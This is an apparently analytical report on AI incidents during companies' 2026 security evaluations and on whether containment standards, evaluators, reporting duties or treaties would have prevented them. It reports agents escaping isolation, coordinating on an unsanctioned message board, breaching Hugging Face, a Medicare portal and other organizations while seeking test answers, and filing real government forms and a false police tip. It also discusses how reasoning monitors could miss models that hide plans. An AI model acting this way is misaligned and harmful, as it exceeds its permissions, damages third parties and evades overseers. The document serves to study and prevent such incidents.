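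The Cold War offers only partial support for the hope that narrow agreements build trust for larger ones. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. They signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement a day before their first limits on nuclear missiles. In both cases, the narrow agreement had too little time to build much trust before the larger one was signed. The Cuban missile crisis and the later improvement in relations probably better explain why the two countries reached both the narrow and the larger agreements.

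Whether talks can lead to limits on AI depends on what each government prefers. If each would rather win than have both hold back, honest incident reports won't remove the temptation to cheat, and only inspections and penalties could. If each would rather have both hold back but fears that the other is racing, every honest report makes that fear a little less reasonable. A government that warned its rival about an embarrassing accident, with enough detail to stop the damage, would be accepting some harm to itself to show that it could be trusted. Neither government is publicly known to have done this yet.

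## Would any of these arrangements have prevented the AI incidents of 2026?

Probably none of the arrangements in force in 2026 would have prevented the year's best-documented AI incidents. Nearly all of the arrangements concern models that a company is about to release, but these incidents happened during the companies' own tests. A standard for isolating and monitoring such tests would have had the best chance of preventing them, but the pledges and testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted didn't include one.

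Most of the evidence comes from the two companies. Their reports are detailed and often embarrassing, which makes them more credible, but outsiders have checked only parts of them.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, without some of the safeguards used in its products. The most active model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, with fewer safeguards than the commercial version.

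OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied a little private test data into a public dataset. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents that shared an unsanctioned message board. The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Many already had the answer they needed and were trying to satisfy an extra check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't have.

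OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the security test, but the people on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a shared service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back online the next day. The leaders who dealt with the outage didn't realize how much the agents had been communicating.

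Hugging Face discovered the attack itself. It published a notice on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI investigated after an alert on 19 July. It connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day, and disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

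### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes another case, using emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

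OpenAI hadn't released this model either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company found the breach while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but didn't tell the Australians until 10 September, when it emailed a public address for security tips.

Services Australia read the email the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public later that month. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

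### Anthropic's open connection

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. The earliest breach was in April. An outside company, Irregular, had provided the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

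In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another model published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to gain further access. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

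Anthropic had identified all three cases by 24 July and sent notices to the organizations on 27 July. At first it reached only two of them, and neither had noticed anything. It published its account on 30 July. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports a fourth breach, from January 2026, that the first review had missed. Anthropic found it in August while gathering material for METR.

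In July, Anthropic regarded the breaches mainly as an operational failure, because the models had been misinformed about their surroundings. In its September reassessment, it found that the models had repeatedly disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and shown a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task. Both explanations may be right, but the first calls for better test environments and the second for better training.

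### Visa applications and a false murder tip

The mildest of the four cases involved an Anthropic test model that submitted 20 applications for US visas through a live State Department website. The department processed none of them, and the model didn't break into any department systems, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The model sent 19 of the applications in August and one in May. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the August applications to 2025 and the May one to 2026, but other outlets give only the months.

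Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased model that submitted a real government form because the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. This may explain the visa applications, but Anthropic hasn't named the agency that received the form.

Anthropic found these incidents in late September, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24, and contacted officials on 8 October. The company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) the next day. It judged the real-world impact minimal, which seems fair for the visa applications.

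The same disclosure covered the false tip to Philadelphia police. A Claude model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the police learned of it on 7 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). A spam filter had caught the tip before investigators saw it, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

### How long the victims waited

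Legal deadlines for reporting an incident normally start when the company learns of it. The table therefore separates the days before discovery from the days after, and compares the days after with New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline. The comparison is only a rough guide, because these laws require reports to state authorities and probably would not cover most of these incidents.

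| Incident | Days from event to discovery | Days from discovery to notice | Within 72 hours? | Within 15 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | 8 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare portal | 55 | 29 | No | No |
| Anthropic's earliest breach at Irregular | 85 to 114 | 3 | Just about | Yes |
| Visa application in May | 120 to 150 | About 10 | No | Yes |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 | 9 | No | Yes |

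Some figures are ranges because the companies gave only the month for certain events. The figures for the visa application assume that Anthropic found it on 28 September, the day it found the Philadelphia tip. If the other 19 applications date from August 2025, the State Department learned of them more than 400 days later.

In the Medicare case, 18 June and 10 September are 84 days apart, though the real interval was about a day shorter because the first date is in American time and the second in Australian time. OpenAI couldn't have reported the breach during the first 55 days if it didn't know about it, but the other 29 are hard to excuse. In September OpenAI set itself a target of 12 business days for publishing incidents that need only a minor investigation. By that standard, the public would have heard about the breach by 28 August.

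The Hugging Face figures make OpenAI look better than they should, because they measure from the break-in and count the alert of 19 July as the discovery. If the discovery was the alert of 27 June, when staff already knew that agents were misusing the test environment, OpenAI took 23 days to tell anyone affected outside the company. A reporting law would have to specify which of these dates the reporting period starts from, and a company will usually prefer the later one.

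### What the companies had promised

Both companies had made the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul pledge, and both had testing agreements with CAISI. California's SB 53 had been in force since January. These arrangements covered releases, severe risks and the companies' own policies. None specified how to isolate a test or required a company to warn third parties whose computers its agents had entered.

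The White House Accord came on 29 September, after all these events. Anthropic had found the false murder tip the day before. It signed the Accord and told the police eight days later, which was consistent with the Accord's terms.

Most of the earlier arrangements were in force and applied to the companies involved, but they didn't cover what those companies were doing, so better compliance would have made little difference.

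The next table gives a rough answer for each case and each type of safeguard. "Supported" means the dates or a company's own findings back the answer, and "conjecture" means the answer is plausible but rests mostly on reasoning.

| | Testing before release | Containment standard | Independent evaluator | Reporting duty | Treaty limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No (supported) | Probably (partly supported) | Perhaps (conjecture) | Perhaps, if it covered near misses (conjecture) | Yes, if early enough (conjecture) |
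| Medicare portal | No (supported) | Perhaps (conjecture) | Earlier discovery (conjecture) | Same breach, earlier repair (supported) | Yes, if early enough (conjecture) |
| Anthropic's breaches | No (supported) | Yes (supported) | Earlier discovery (partly supported) | No (supported) | Yes, if early enough (conjecture) |
| Visa applications | Probably not (conjecture) | Yes (supported) | Earlier discovery (conjecture) | No (supported) | Perhaps not (conjecture) |

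### Testing was the dangerous part

Pre-deployment testing can't prevent an incident that happens during the testing itself. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, and Anthropic's models were doing a similar exercise. CAISI might have tested the models later, before their release, but OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that led the attack, so its testing agreement might not have covered the prototype.

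More testing of this kind could have made an incident more likely. Each time testers evaluate a model's hacking ability with safeguards removed, the model has another chance to escape. Government testers face the same risk, since companies can give CAISSI models with reduced safeguards. If a model escaped from the government's own test environment, the government would be badly placed to criticize a company.

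Testing during training is more promising. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to its prototype and found that the model had increasingly probed the limits of its environment and had been rewarded for it. Agents had also shared data with each other more often as training went on. An examiner with access to those records in May or June might have noticed these trends. But OpenAI found them after the attack, when it knew what to look for, so an examiner could have missed them.

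The false murder tip is a partial exception, because Anthropic had released the model responsible, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 2025. Testers could in principle have discovered beforehand that it submitted forms it shouldn't, but they would have had to give it a realistic form and watch what it did. Few would have thought of a murder tip, though a general test for unwanted form submissions isn't hard to imagine.

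### A containment standard

A containment standard would set minimum rules for testing and training a capable model. It might require developers to check that supposedly closed connections are closed, monitor the agents as they would a product, and name someone who must stop the run if the agents get out.

Such a standard would almost certainly have prevented Anthropic's breaches. The models couldn't have reached any outside organization if someone had checked the internet connection and shut it off. Anthropic itself lists careful validation of internet access and real-time monitoring among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Two specialist companies failed to take these inexpensive precautions, which is a good argument for putting them in a written standard.

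The Hugging Face incident is a harder case. OpenAI had isolated its agents, but they escaped through flaws that nobody knew about, so a rule that required only a closed environment would have failed. OpenAI had also developed monitors that check a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and controls it uses in its products could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test.

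These numbers are encouraging but probably too optimistic. OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognize this kind of behaviour after studying the attack, so it was partly testing them on behaviour it had already prepared them to catch. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

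OpenAI has since adopted a rule that might have mattered more. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On 27 June the staff had already traced the alert to real misbehaviour, so under this rule they should have paused the run. Whether that would have protected Hugging Face depends on whether the pause would have lasted until somebody understood the problem. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, but it resumed testing two days later and the agents got out again.

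The choice of tasks also contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (about 22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A standard could let agents give up on a task without penalty. This would be better than removing every unsolved task, because companies use those tasks to discover when a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't.

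In the visa case, Anthropic had deliberately let its models use live websites, and the Medicare agent presumably needed the web to research medical spending. Cutting off internet access would have prevented both incidents, and Anthropic has now done so for all its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour. But without access to the real internet, agents are hard to evaluate for work that depends on it. A less drastic rule could let agents read websites but block them from submitting forms. That would have stopped the visa applications, but it might not have stopped the Medicare agent, which got in through a public page that accepted ordinary queries.

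Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't think better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This seems right, since a standard that would have contained July's agents might not contain their successors. The standard would have to change often, and someone outside the company would have to check it.

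### An independent evaluator with what access?

Outside scrutiny has already led to the discovery of one breach. Anthropic's own search missed the January incident, and the company found it later because it was preparing material for METR. METR hadn't yet examined anything, so the expectation of a competent outside review was evidently enough to make Anthropic look again.

An outside evaluator can also contribute to an incident. Irregular, which evaluates models for Anthropic, provided the environments where the breaches began. An evaluator that tests dangerous capabilities needs the same containment as the developer, and an agreement that only adds evaluators would create more places where incidents could begin.

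At OpenAI, insiders saw the warning signs but the right people didn't act on them. An outside evaluator stationed at the company and reporting to its board might have escalated the matter in June. This is conjecture, because the evaluator might also have accepted the on-call staff's judgment that the run could continue. An evaluator without the power to stop a run would still have depended on OpenAI's executives to stop it.

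Random checks would probably not have been enough. The six runs that breached other organizations were among 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed. An auditor who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six, and reading 10,000 would have raised that to only 36 percent. Evaluators need tools that search all the records, and the records must be complete. Anthropic's first review missed the January breach because it left out a whole batch.

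The investigations after the incidents varied a lot in access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI, covering the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs of late May. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

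According to The Decoder, METR also thinks investigators should be able to run the models themselves, interview staff, and search training data to see how often similar behaviour occurred. Such an investigation would be too slow for an emergency, but it would help determine whether a breach resulted from a bad test environment or from something the model had learned, and therefore whether closing the connection is enough.

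### What an earlier report would have changed

A duty to tell victims promptly would have helped Australia. Services Australia took its portal offline five days after OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had written within 72 hours of 12 August, and the agency had responded as quickly, it would have closed the flaw around 20 August instead of 15 September, giving other attackers 26 fewer days to use it. The breach would still have happened, and the portal would still have been exposed for about two months.

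The Australian documents also show that a company's report may not get prompt attention. OpenAI wrote to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency at first treated the matter as low impact. A reporting duty should therefore specify who receives the warning. An agreement between OpenAI and the US government wouldn't have solved this problem for Australia. An international arrangement could help, even if it only listed each country's emergency contacts.

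Governments don't always want publicity either. On 18 September, a Services Australia official said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. There can be good reasons to delay publication, such as an unrepaired flaw. But a duty to report to governments wouldn't by itself inform anyone else.

Reporting rules could have prevented the Hugging Face attack only if they covered near misses. Suppose OpenAI had been obliged to report the activity it found on 27 June. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, when the agents were already inside. Even with the shorter deadline, an official would have had to understand why agents leaving each other notes was dangerous and then persuade OpenAI to stop. OpenAI's staff hadn't reached that conclusion, so expecting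 a government office to reach it with a few days' notice seems optimistic.

A reporting duty would have changed almost nothing about Anthropic's breaches, because the company sent its notices three days after finding them. Most of the delay came before it found them. A law could shorten that delay by requiring developers to search their records regularly. Anthropic found its first three breaches within two days of starting to search, and it could have searched in May.

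### Warnings between companies

Incidents at Irregular also involved Google's Gemini and Meta's models. A contractor that works for several developers can make the same mistake with each of them, which raises the question of whether a shared warning would have prevented repeats.

A warning system could have helped only after somebody had noticed a problem. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review in late July, so there was no warning to pass on before any tests that Google or Meta ran earlier. For later tests, Irregular could have called its other clients as soon as it heard from Anthropic on 27 July, and checking their connections would probably have prevented an incident if the cause was the same. It is therefore conjecture that a warning system would have prevented the Gemini and Meta incidents, because that depends on the date and cause of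 each.

There is better evidence that warnings lead companies to look for breaches of their own. Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and had found all three breaches by 24 July. If OpenAI had warned its competitors about its agents in late May, Anthropic might have searched its records in June. That would have been too late to prevent the April breach, but perhaps not later ones. If Anthropic had noticed the January breach when it happened, it would have had about three months to check its other test environments before the April breach.

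These developers already had an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, so a missing agreement can't be the whole explanation. A company may not realize that an odd event is worth sharing, or may prefer to keep an embarrassing one to itself. A contractor has another reason to stay silent, because its clients expect confidentiality. Developers could deal with this fairly easily through a contract clause requiring an evaluator to warn all its clients of a failure in its environments, without naming the company involved.

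### A treaty limit

A strict limit on training would have prevented most of these incidents if it had come into force early enough. Under the ceiling in MIRI's draft, OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't legally have built new models like those involved. But the draft dates only from November 2025, and no government had adopted anything like it. It could have prevented these incidents only if the world's governments had agreed to it and found the chips within a few months.

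The draft treaty leaves existing models in use, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was already available when it was written, so the model could still have invented its murder tip. If 19 of the 20 visa applications date from August 2025, they came before the draft. The treaty is aimed at much more powerful systems, and its supporters could reasonably say that preventing incidents like these is not its purpose.

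A less ambitious treaty could require countries to apply a containment standard to their developers. This would fit these incidents better than a ceiling on computing, and governments would give up less. But verifying compliance would require access to the companies' test environments, and in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases domestic law could have imposed the same standard sooner.

### The agents linked to Tencent

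In October 2026 a research group with roots in California reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese technology company Tencent was seeking information from a map app. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) quotes Tencent's reply that some agents had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior" during evaluations of third-party models. The company said it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination.

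This looks like a smaller version of what happened in the United States, again during testing, but the evidence is thin. No one has reported serious damage, and no independent investigator has published an account from inside the company. If the agents went beyond what Tencent had authorized, the episode was an AI incident, though nowhere near a crisis.

None of the American arrangements would have applied to Tencent, which hasn't signed the White House Accord or the Seoul commitments and has no testing agreement with CAISSI. The reference to third-party models raises another problem, because an agreement with every leading developer could still miss a company that tests someone else's models. A containment standard should therefore apply to whoever runs the agents.

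It's also hard to tell how common such incidents are in China. Kyle Chan of Brookings says that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". American security companies have reported that Kimi, a family of models from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, found ways to get online when it shouldn't have. Incidents may appear concentrated in the United States partly because of which companies searched their records and published what they found. The planned US-China incident channel could eventually reveal more incidents in China, but only if Chinese companies report them to their own government first.

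### Small incidents and larger crises

All these incidents stayed within what the developers and victims could handle, so they provide only limited evidence about how to prevent a crisis. Even the Hugging Face incident may have come closer to exceeding that limit than it seems. OpenAI tried to shut down every copy of the model family responsible and reported on 23 July that it had, but it found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Those copies were all on computers that OpenAI controlled. If agents had copied a model to rented machines in several countries, a well-run test environment would no longer have been much use.

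A crisis could also start in other ways. Someone who uses a released model to design a pathogen doesn't need the model to escape, so testing before release and strong safeguards matter far more in that case than these four incidents suggest. A misunderstanding between governments could begin with an intrusion as limited as the one in Australia, if the victim were a rival of the United States and found the traces itself.

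Investigators could also understand fairly easily what the models in these cases had done, because the models wrote down their reasoning, left readable messages and often described exactly what they were doing. OpenAI's best evidence that monitoring would have worked depends on these readable records. If later models reason in ways people can't read, or learn to keep incriminating plans out of their written reasoning, the same monitors could miss an attack just like the one in July.

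Customers also use agents mainly because they can act on real systems, for example to book flights, answer email or repair a server, so a company can't disconnect these agents from the internet as it can during a test. As more of this work moves to agents, a larger share of incidents will probably begin after release, when containment is weakest and prevention depends mostly on the safeguards built into the product.
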